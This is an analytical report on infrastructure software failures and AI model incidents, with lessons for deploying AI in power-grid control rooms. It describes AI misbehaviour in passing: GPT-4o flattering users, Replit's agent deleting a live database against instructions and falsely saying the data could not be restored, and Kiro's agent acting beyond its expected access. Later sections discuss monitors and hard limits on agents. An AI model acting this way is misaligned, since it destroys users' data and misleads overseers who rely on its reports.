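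Anthropic noticed such losses in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different defect in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of settings and numbers of requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic began to correct the routing error 30 days after it first appeared. The company had regularly evaluated its systems and tried changes on small groups first, but it concluded that it had relied too much on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass an evaluation.

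A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points. Engineers would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to be twice the random error in the score. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, and 625 questions are enough. Even a very large test on a separate system would have missed the routing error, because only the live service sent requests to the wrong servers.

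The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. The compiler defect was harder still to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. In its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic later thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

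InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The criticism is fair for the compiler defect. Finding the most probable tokens is arithmetic with a right answer, so a test could have caught the defect by comparing the shortcut with the slower exact method, if it covered the settings that caused the fault. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method. All three faults were ordinary defects in code or configuration, and they were hard to find mainly because the symptoms were somewhat worse writing and programming.

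### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following year, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Three changes made Claude Code worse, but customers who connected their own software directly to the models noticed nothing.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. This was a poor trade-off rather than a defect. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

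The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A coding mistake made the program keep deleting it at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The mistake had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic did not fix it until 10 April.

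Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model in its system prompt to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### How a model's errors differ from coding defects

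A program could have caught CrowdStrike's mismatch by counting fields and values, but no such count can show that a model is too agreeable. OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, but someone has to judge whether each answer meets it. An agreeable answer may be the right one if the user is correct. In Leveson's terms, the GPT-4o case was closer to a mistaken requirement than to a coding error, because the training process did what its designers had set it up to do.

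A model's output also varies between runs, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 50 attempts, a tester who asks once will see nothing wrong 98% of the time. The tester would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conventional software can be unpredictable too, as the alarm program in Ohio was, but that was a defect, whereas the variation in a language model is usually part of the design. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness, but the model may still give a dangerous answer when a question is phrased in a way that nobody tested.

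Many of a model's wrong answers look right. A Thai word in the middle of an English sentence is obviously a mistake, but flattering advice reads like good advice, and GPT-4o's users gave it good ratings. When a computer crashes, its owner knows to stop relying on it, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer will probably act on it and may never trace the consequences back to the model.

Correcting a model is also harder. Two more lines of code would have kept CrowdStrike's driver from crashing, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no engineer can find the few that make it flatter people. OpenAI therefore had to replace the whole model and lose whatever the update had improved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example of this difficulty. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and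 gremlins increasingly often, and OpenAI traced this to a reward that favoured such metaphors in an optional "Nerdy" personality.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. On average, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others. But a feedback loop in training had spread the habit beyond that personality, so switching the personality off could not fully remove the habit. Faults in the software around a model are easier to correct. For example, Anthropic undid one of its 2026 mistakes by deleting a single instruction.

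Finally, a model's behaviour can change without any action by its users. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that had carefully tested ChatGPT for some task in March would have been using a different model by the end of April, and might not have known that its tests were out of date. Conventional software supplied over the internet has the same problem, but its makers can usually list which functions they changed, whereas retraining a model can alter its answers on subjects its developers did not mean to change.

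### What a model can do that ordinary software cannot

AI models have some advantages over conventional software. A model in place of Knight Capital's router might have detected that a 300-share order had become thousands of shares, explained what looked wrong and checked with a person before continuing, even if nobody had foreseen that failure. Models can also tolerate errors that would crash a conventional program, as Claude did when it finished a sensible answer after a wrong token.

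These abilities are useful but not dependable. Claude's skill at recovering was one reason Anthropic's tests missed the faults. When Claude Code lost Claude's earlier reasoning, Claude carried on with the task, although a careful worker would have reported the gap in its record. A model's explanation is another output of the same model, so it can also be wrong. For example, Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his deleted data could not be restored.

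### Why a second model may be a weak check

A common precaution is to have one or two other models check a model's work. Suppose two checkers examine 100,000 errors and each misses 5% of them. The number that get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones.

| Which errors the checkers miss | Missed by both | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each misses 5% at random, independently of the other | 250 | 0.25% |
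| 10% of errors are hard, and each checker independently misses half of those and no others | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 5,000 | 5% |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing, like FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003. In the middle row, the checkers share no code and have not copied each other, yet ten times as many errors get through as in the first row, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Measuring each checker separately would give a 5% miss rate in all three cases.

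Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment and was then run on a million more.

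Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 tests.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so the mistakes did not come from copying. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and showed only that N-version programming is less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them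 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked the same question about programs written by language models. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, and collected five solutions for each combination, or about 200,000 programs in total. They discarded those that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

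If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should have about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures in common. For example, two programs that each fail 4 tests out of 10 should share 1.6 failures on average. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number. This is bad for a safety check, because a second program is most useful as a check in unusual conditions.

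The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 95%. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved just 24% of the possible improvement, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Five programs from the most complementary pair of models achieved 69%, but no combination beat the best single model.

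Some programs that seemed to fail differently had the same underlying mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

The study is limited as evidence about today's checkers because it left out the largest models, and those it tested are well behind the best available in December 2026. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so the overlap between developers' best models may be smaller now. However, several programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. The study also tested how models write programs, not how they check them, though a model that misunderstands a problem when solving it will probably accept a solution with the same misunderstanding.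 A company can measure the overlap for its own task by giving both checkers the same known errors and counting how many both miss.

How much code a reviewer can see also matters. After Anthropic found the mistake that deleted Claude's reasoning, it had two of its models review the faulty change again. Opus 4.7, given related code from other parts of the system, found the mistake, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. One mistake is not enough to rank the models, and Anthropic already knew the change was faulty. Still, the mistake lay where several systems met, so a reviewer who saw only the changed lines could easily have missed it. Anthropic responded by giving its automated reviewers access to more of the surrounding code.

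## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The failures in the table began with different mistakes, from a race condition to a badly balanced training reward. The table leaves out the bank and NSA outages of November 2026 because the operators have not said which change caused them.

| Case | Defect | Dormant for | Trigger | Position and reach | Time to stop and repair | Warning missed | Safe state |
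|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio alarm, 2003 | Race condition | Over 3 million hours of customer use | Two writes within milliseconds | Main source of warnings in one control room | Alarms back next morning, power in up to four days (US) | Calls from neighbours and power plants | None for the alarm; load shedding for the grid, unused |
| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one server, without a working counter | 7 years | Orders with a reused flag | Sent orders without approval; 154 stocks | 45 minutes; loss permanent | 97 emails | Disconnecting from the market, used late |
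| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 20 values for 21 fields | 5 months | First rule to read field 21 | Windows kernel; 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to stop, days to repair | None known | None automatic |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Lock contention | Over 3 months | Maintenance, extra traffic and a daily peak | Gateway to Exchange Online; 74 countries | Almost 24 hours | Isolated server failures | None; regional barriers failed |
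| US flights, 2026 | Disputed: router software or settings | Unknown | Installation on a faulty fibre line | Shared network; 17 of 22 centres | Under 5 hours to stop, days of cancellations | Failed attempt in October, fault in Texas | Ground stop, used |
| Replit agent, 2025 | Direct access to a live database | Unknown | Agent ran a delete command | One customer | Repair time unreported | None reported | Earlier copy, used |
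| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Access broader than expected | Unknown | Agent rebuilt a live system | One service in one region | 13 hours | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Training that favoured flattery | Not dormant | Release | About 500 million weekly users | 3 to 4 days | Testers' doubts | Previous version, used |
| Claude, 2025 | Three faults in serving the models | Up to 8 months | Traffic change, removal of a workaround | Up to 16% of one model's requests | 44 days for the slowest | User complaints | None |
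| Claude Code, 2026 | Repeated deletion of the model's reasoning | Not dormant | Return to a session after an hour | Users of one product | 15 days | None reported | None |

### Shared patterns and their exceptions

At Knight, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, a defect had no effect for months or years until routine work triggered it. The Ohio alarm fits this pattern less well, because its trigger was a rare coincidence of timing. GPT-4o does not fit it, because the new version flattered people from the day of its release.

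Several components also had nothing outside them to limit their mistakes. Knight's router could send any number of orders, and the FAA's network did not cut off a site that flooded it. The alarm program in Ohio is an exception, because it took no actions that a limit could have blocked. Its operators had no sign that it had stopped. Microsoft had barriers between regions, but they failed.

Many of the losses were large because a lot of people depended on the same software. Knight's loss instead began because one of its eight servers differed from the seven that worked. Staff then spread the fault by making those seven match the eighth. Keeping machines identical prevents this kind of mismatch, but it also makes a fault in their shared software more damaging.

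In most of the cases, somebody received a warning. CrowdStrike seems to be an exception, because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Attempted repairs made the failure worse at Knight, and Microsoft's automatic recovery spread its outage. Ticong (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that Microsoft blamed recovery failures as well as the Windows defect. Kiro's deletion at Amazon was also an attempted repair. In contrast, restoring the old version of GPT-4o worked well, as did blocking the two sites flooding the FAA's network.

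### Which factor made each loss large

In the formula L = N × h × T, Knight's loss was large almost entirely because *h*, the harm per hour, was high. The failure affected only one firm for three quarters of an hour, but that firm lost about $613 million an hour.

In the CrowdStrike outage, *N* and *T* mattered most. If the outage cost $5 billion, the low end of the estimates for the largest US companies, each of the 8.5 million machines accounts for about $590, or roughly $25 an hour for a machine that was down for a day. About 25 million such machines would have to be down at once to lose money as fast as Knight did.

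The formula is harder to apply to the 2003 blackout, because the alarm failed in one control room and the cascade that followed determined *N*. In the Microsoft outage, *N* was very large and *T* was up to a day.

The ground stop shows how a safe state can reduce *h*. Thousands of flights were cancelled, but the harm was delay and expense instead of collisions. The Claude faults of 2025 did little harm per request but lasted for weeks, so *T* was the dominant factor. For GPT-4o, *N* was very large, but nobody has measured *h*, which was probably close to zero for most users and serious for a few.

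### The defects that did little harm

These cases are well known because of how they turned out, so it is risky to infer causes from what they share. Suppose 10,000 companies run similar systems, and 8,000 of them have no independent limit on what their software can do. If such limits made no difference and one company in 1,000 had a disaster, eight of the ten disasters would happen at companies without a limit. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that the lack of a limit was the cause. To test that, they would also need to look at the 9,990 companies that had no disaster.

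*Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, by Meta engineers KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), describes some of the cases missing from the table. Meta checks every change to its code and settings while releasing it in stages, and these checks regularly stop defects that passed every earlier test. Many of these defects may be as bad as the ones in the table, but they never become famous because they reach only a few machines. Meta does not publish how many there are, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of such defects leads to a disaster.

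This objection weakens some of the patterns more than others. Latent defects are so common in large programs that finding one after a disaster is very little evidence of anything. The case for a limit at Knight does not depend on comparing it with other companies, because it is clear how a limit would have blocked the excess orders. The claim that ignored warnings lead to disasters is weaker, because staff also ignore many warnings on days when nothing goes wrong.

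Hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a warning appears before 90% of accidents but also on 1% of ordinary days, and an accident happens on one day in 10,000. Investigators will find the warning before most accidents, yet on a day when an operator sees it, the chance of an accident is less than 1%.

Meta's engineers found that people stop investigating when false alarms are frequent. Knight's 97 emails may have been easy to overlook for a similar reason. Over a year, Meta's engineers cut the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers test a new check on 30 days of past data.

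Hindsight also makes the defect seem more important than it was. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) note in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that it can take months to work out the sequence of events in a large blackout. The finished account gives a single sequence from the first fault to the last, but events could have gone differently at many points. In Ohio, for example, the alarm's failure did no damage for the first 51 minutes.

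### Studies of many incidents

Collections of incidents avoid some of these problems, because researchers include small failures as well as famous ones. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gathers reports from the operators and users of cloud services, websites and online games. Operators rated most of their failures as minor, while user reports indicated moderate ones. This may be partly because operators who see a small drop in traffic do not realise how many people it represents.

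The researchers also read the 2020 failure reports from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. Configuration errors were the most common cause, by a wide margin among outages that affected several regions. Knight's missed server, the FAA's router and Kiro's access rights fit this pattern better than the race condition in Ohio does. However, about 46% of the events had no stated cause, so the ranking could be wrong if operators are more willing to explain some kinds of failure than others.

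Even large collections can be selective. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of incident reports for testing how well language models diagnose failures. It excludes reports that did not give both a cause and a repair, and drops three companies whose reports mostly lacked that detail. These exclusions make sense for a test that needs correct answers, but they remove the failures that nobody could explain.

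*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI services with other cloud services, using Microsoft's records of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incidents that people reported before automatic monitors did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
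| Average time to limit the harm (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitoring of the AI services missed more real incidents and raised more false alarms. This matches the GPT-4o and Claude cases, in which user complaints played a large part. Part of the gap may be due to the services being new, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. The data end before most of the AI cases in the table, so monitoring may have improved since.

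Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all those incidents by changing code. They often chose a quicker fix, such as returning to an earlier version. At Knight, doing so made the problem worse.

### Why large blackouts are not freak events

The best evidence on how the size of failures varies comes from power grids, because US utilities must report every blackout above certain thresholds, whether or not it becomes famous. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed 22 years of these reports, from 1984 to 2006. The reports cover blackouts from all causes, including storms, not only software failures.

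The researchers ranked the blackouts by size, which gives the share that were larger than any size *x*. Above a certain size, that share follows a *power law*:

P(size > *x*) = C*x*^(−α)

Here C is a constant and the exponent α measures how quickly large blackouts become rare. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare. The researchers found the blackout size above which a power law best fitted the data, then estimated α from the blackouts above that size. With size measured by lost power, α was 1.16 for North America as a whole, 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern grid, where the fit was poor.

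Distributions like this have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to matter. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. The table compares the western blackouts with an invented thin-tailed distribution in which each additional 500 megawatts (MW) cuts the number of blackouts by 45%. The two agree at 500 and 1,000 MW, so someone who had seen only blackouts of about those sizes could not tell them apart.

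| Larger than | Western blackouts, per 1,000 | Thin-tailed distribution, per 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 MW | 810 | 710 |
| 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 2 |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.005 |

At about 1,000 blackouts every 200 years, the western grid has one above 10,000 MW about once every 11 years, whereas the thin-tailed distribution would predict one roughly every 37,500 years. The gap is smaller if the distribution is instead matched to the average blackout size in the real data, but blackouts above 10,000 MW are still about 26 times as common in the data as the distribution predicts.

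The rare large blackouts also account for most of the expected cost. Carreras and colleagues assumed that a blackout's cost rises with its size to the power of 1.5, because larger blackouts last longer. On that assumption, western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the risk (probability multiplied by cost) of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is proportional to size, they carry two to three times the risk.

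Averages are a poor guide to such a system. Western blackouts above 100 MW cut off about 1,500 MW on average, but the average for a single year falls within 500 MW of that only 15% of the time. A utility therefore can't infer much about its risk of a disaster from several good years.

Dobson and colleagues found similar patterns in studies of Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, and attribute the patterns to cascades. In a simple model, each failed component causes an average of λ further failures. If λ is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − λ) failures in total, which is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When λ is close to 1, identical first failures can lead to anything from a single lost line to a collapse, and the sizes of the cascades follow a power law.

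They also suggest that grids might stay near that point because growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts prompt utilities to add more. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the wide variation in blackout sizes to the wide variation in city sizes. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a power law did not describe all the European data it examined, though *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) fitted a power law to seven years of European outages.

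The cause of the heavy tails matters in judging whether the result applies to software. If cascades cause them, overloaded servers may well produce them too. If the sizes of cities cause them, software failures could have heavy tails for a similar reason, because a few suppliers have far more customers than the rest. The incident collections above don't show either for software. They mostly rate the severity of a failure on a coarse scale instead of measuring the loss.

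### Prevention or containment?

Engineers disagree about whether to focus on preventing these failures or on limiting the damage. Bernardi and colleagues argue that prevention is the only way to avoid the damage, and they favour *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the cases someone tries. They cite a defect in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had survived extensive reviews and testing.

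A proof could have ruled out CrowdStrike's mistake, because "never read past the end of a list" is a precise rule. A proof could also have ruled out two processes writing to the Ohio alarm list at once. But Knight's new code worked, and no proof about it would have revealed that a technician had missed a server. A specification that separates flattery from deserved praise would be even harder to write. Verification is therefore strongest against coding defects, which are only some of the mistakes in the table. It also depends on someone having specified the right behaviour, which was Leveson's concern.

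Meta's engineers assume that some defects will appear only under real traffic. Their system compares the first machines to receive a change with machines that have not received it, and in most cases automatically restores the old version if something looks wrong. This works without anyone knowing the cause. However, every false alarm delays a release and those waiting behind it. The system can miss defects that take hours to show or that harm a different service, so Meta also checks services that depend on the one that changed.

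The data collected by Talluri and colleagues are some indirect evidence that containment helps. According to operators' own reports, websites failed less often than the cloud services they ran on, probably because the websites' designers had prepared for cloud failures. A typical failure takes at least as long to repair as it did 20 years ago, but the slowest repairs are 4 to 10 times faster. The older records come from different kinds of systems, so this comparison is rough.

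Prevention reduces how often failures happen and containment reduces the loss from each one, so they work best together. Suppose a supplier would have one $5 billion failure every ten years without either, an average loss of $500 million a year. Preventing 90% of these failures cuts the average to $50 million. Containing each one to 1% of its size cuts it to $5 million, and doing both cuts it to $500,000. Containment is especially valuable when a few very large failures account for most of the losses, since nobody can tell in advance which small mistakes will lead to them.

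Perrow's doubt that safety measures always make a system safer applies to containment too. In a simulation, Dobson and colleagues prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small failures became rarer, but large ones became more common. Utilities in the model strengthened lines only after a blackout, so with fewer small blackouts the grid gradually lost its spare capacity. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up for a bigger one.

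Software companies can avoid that trap by making repairs after contained failures. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined 1,302 follow-up tasks from 2015 to 2025 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Engineers completed most of the changes they proposed after incidents. They gave these changes high priority but, on average, finished them no faster than other changes.

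## Lessons for AI models in similar positions

Power companies and grid operators already use AI models, mostly to advise their staff, and at least one supplier offers models that act more independently. The earlier failures suggest five precautions for models in such positions. Official guidance recommends versions of all five, but most of the evidence for them comes from conventional software.

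### Where AI models are in use or on trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations in real time. The models are specialised, not general-purpose.

California's grid operator, CAISO, has a generative AI system called Genie that helps staff process requests to take equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the project began with months of meetings with more than 200 staff, and that Genie is meant to speed up their work, not make predictions. CAISO planned to adopt it fully only if it saved time without making the grid less reliable, according to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*.

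*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an AI tool that helps operators deal with grid alarms and runs on local computers. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, built it to do the job that alarm software failed to do in Ohio in 2003. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy also pays for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

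Utilities in New York use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). On 17 September 2026 the state's regulators began an audit of AI at gas, water and electricity companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). They will also require each utility to report on its AI use twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The companies may struggle to write these reports. An expert told Wilden (2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

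AI models may get more authority in computer security, where attacks can move faster than people can respond. The US standards agency NIST includes autonomous agents that respond to cyber incidents in its list of systems that infrastructure operators may use (Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*). Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), encourages organisations to adopt AI for security but advises them to start with lower-risk tasks.

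Less is public about trading and payments. FINRA's suggestions to brokers about AI agents imply that some brokers already use them or plan to.

### Advising and acting

A model can predict that a power line will overload, recommend a remedy, choose one or carry it out. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A person can catch a mistake at each of the other three steps if the model only predicts, but the mistake reaches the equipment directly if the model also executes.

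The most detailed official advice on placing AI in infrastructure is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. *Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. The agencies advise particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. In the uses they survey, language models are typically used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant, while specialised models are used closer to the machinery.

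That division may not last. OATI's *AI Genie* describes a range of agents that ends with an "Autonomy Agent" offering "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy". The phrase could mean that an operator approves every action or only that an operator is watching, which is much riskier. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* names "predictive online control" as one of the laboratory's aims for generative AI.

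A model that only gives advice can still be unsafe. FirstEnergy's alarm program had no control over the grid, but it misled the operators when it stopped issuing alarms.

### A model that sorts alarms

Suppose a control room receives 10,000 alarms a day and a model marks each one as important or unimportant. If it wrongly dismisses one in every 1,000 alarms, it makes ten mistakes a day. These figures are invented, but Kroposki (2025) notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms.

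If the model is an adviser, the operator sees every alarm with the model's label beside it. An operator who judges each alarm independently and catches 95% of the model's ten daily mistakes will miss one every two days. If the model is the only filter, the operator never sees the alarms it dismisses, so all ten get through every day, or 3,650 a year.

The adviser's advantage depends on the operator continuing to check alarms. At 30 seconds each, checking 1,000 alarms takes more than eight hours and turns up one mistake on average. After a few weeks, many operators would stop looking closely at alarms the model had dismissed. They might have no choice, because 10,000 alarms a day leave one person less than nine seconds for each.

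| Arrangement | Model's mistakes per day | Share the operator catches | Missed per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser, with a careful operator | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Adviser, with a trusting operator | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Only filter | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Adviser ten times as accurate, with a trusting operator | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

An adviser that the operator trusts works almost like a filter, although the utility's procedures still describe a person who reviews every alarm. The last row shows that a model ten times as accurate as the original can lead to more missed alarms if a careful operator stops checking because the model is so accurate.

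The catch rates in the table are invented. CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss safety information when an AI system misses it, but give no figure for how often this happens. They ask operators to find out how many false alarms and missed alarms to expect from a system before relying on it.

An average error rate also doesn't show when the mistakes happen. A model that makes none on 364 days and 3,650 on the last day of the year has the same average as one that makes ten every day. The first is far more dangerous, particularly if a storm that day produces alarms unlike those in the model's training data. One failed power line usually sets off several alarms, which protects against scattered mistakes but not against a model that misreads all the alarms of one kind.

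A utility can make the filter safer without improving the model. A simple rule could send some alarms, such as the loss of a major line, to the operator regardless of the model's output. Staff could also review a random 100 of the dismissed alarms each day. At the normal error rate they would find about one mistake every ten days, but if the rate rose to 1 in 50, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one on the first day.

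### The status of the guidance

CISA's voluntary guidance advises operators to consider, among other things, whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI. NIST's more specific advice for infrastructure was only a plan in April 2026, when Sheh and Stanley listed predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation among the needs it would address.

The main document on agents is ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical capabilities. Operators who have already gone beyond the recommended uses will most need the document's more detailed advice.

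Neither document reports tests of how well its measures work. The best evidence on that is still the record of conventional software failures and the few published accounts of faulty AI models.

### Watching the watcher

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio did not know that their alarm program had stopped. An AI model that sorts alarms also needs a monitor, because operators may not notice when it fails. Monitoring a model is harder because a faulty one may keep producing labels that look sensible, while the Ohio program stopped producing alarms altogether. A heartbeat signal would show only that the model was running.

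Sending a model an artificial alarm every minute would quickly reveal whether it had stopped working altogether. A gradual decline takes longer to detect. In 1,440 tests a day, a model that wrongly dismisses 1 alarm in 1,000 would fail one or two, and a model with twice that error rate would fail about three. Engineers would need roughly three days of tests to tell the two error rates apart with reasonable confidence.

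ASD and its partners recommend using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with the system's logs, which the agent should be unable to alter. This would guard against false reports like the one Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin. The monitors should not all be AI models, since different models often make the same mistakes. A simple program that compares switch positions with the alarms on the operator's screen would probably fail in different ways from an AI model.

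The failed restart at FirstEnergy is good evidence for testing the whole path from sensor to screen. There is no equally clear example involving AI. The artificial alarms used in the tests also have to resemble real ones, and a model could pass every test and still dismiss the first sign of an event that nobody had anticipated.

### Limits outside the model

Knight Capital would have lost far less if a separate program had compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The same kind of check works on an AI agent, because it blocks a harmful action whatever the reason for it. On a power grid, for example, an agent could propose a switching operation and conventional contingency analysis software could calculate the result. If the operation would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another line, the software would block it.

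ASD and its partners want constraints that an agent cannot override, and they say an agent should never be able to change its own permissions. They also say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Telling the agent what not to do is not enough, because it can ignore the instruction, as Lemkin's agent did.

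The evidence for hard limits is the strongest of the five because it depends on arithmetic rather than on how a model behaves. If the software blocks orders above $2 million, a confused model can't place $6 billion of such orders. But advice is hard to limit numerically, so a threshold wouldn't stop a model from recommending the wrong repair to an engineer.

Limits can also block the right action in an emergency. In Ohio, operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand, and any sensible everyday limit on an agent would forbid that. People therefore need a way to override the limit quickly.

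Human approval is a weaker limit than it looks when requests are frequent. Someone who approves 200 requests a day may read them as carelessly as Knight's staff read their automated emails. ASD and its partners suggest reducing this burden by having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones, but the agents may all make the same mistake.

### Staging changes to models, prompts and permissions

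CrowdStrike released new code in stages but sent its rule files to everyone at once, because data seemed less risky than code. Companies that use AI could easily repeat this mistake by testing a new model for weeks while letting an engineer change its prompt or permissions in a minute. Changing the prompt or permissions can alter what the model does as much as a new version. For example, a single added instruction made Claude Code worse in 2026.

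ASD and its partners recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first and adding more as evaluations justify it. They also want operators to keep earlier versions ready and to reduce an agent's autonomy after failures. A utility needs its supplier's cooperation to follow this advice, because a supplier that runs the model can change it on its own. CISA and its partners therefore suggest contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that a system can give improper advice.

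A staged rollout works less well when there are few sites. In 2003 North America had about 140 grid control rooms, so a first stage of 1% would have been one or two of them. Engineers who watch a model in one control room during a month of calm weather learn very little about how it will perform in a storm.

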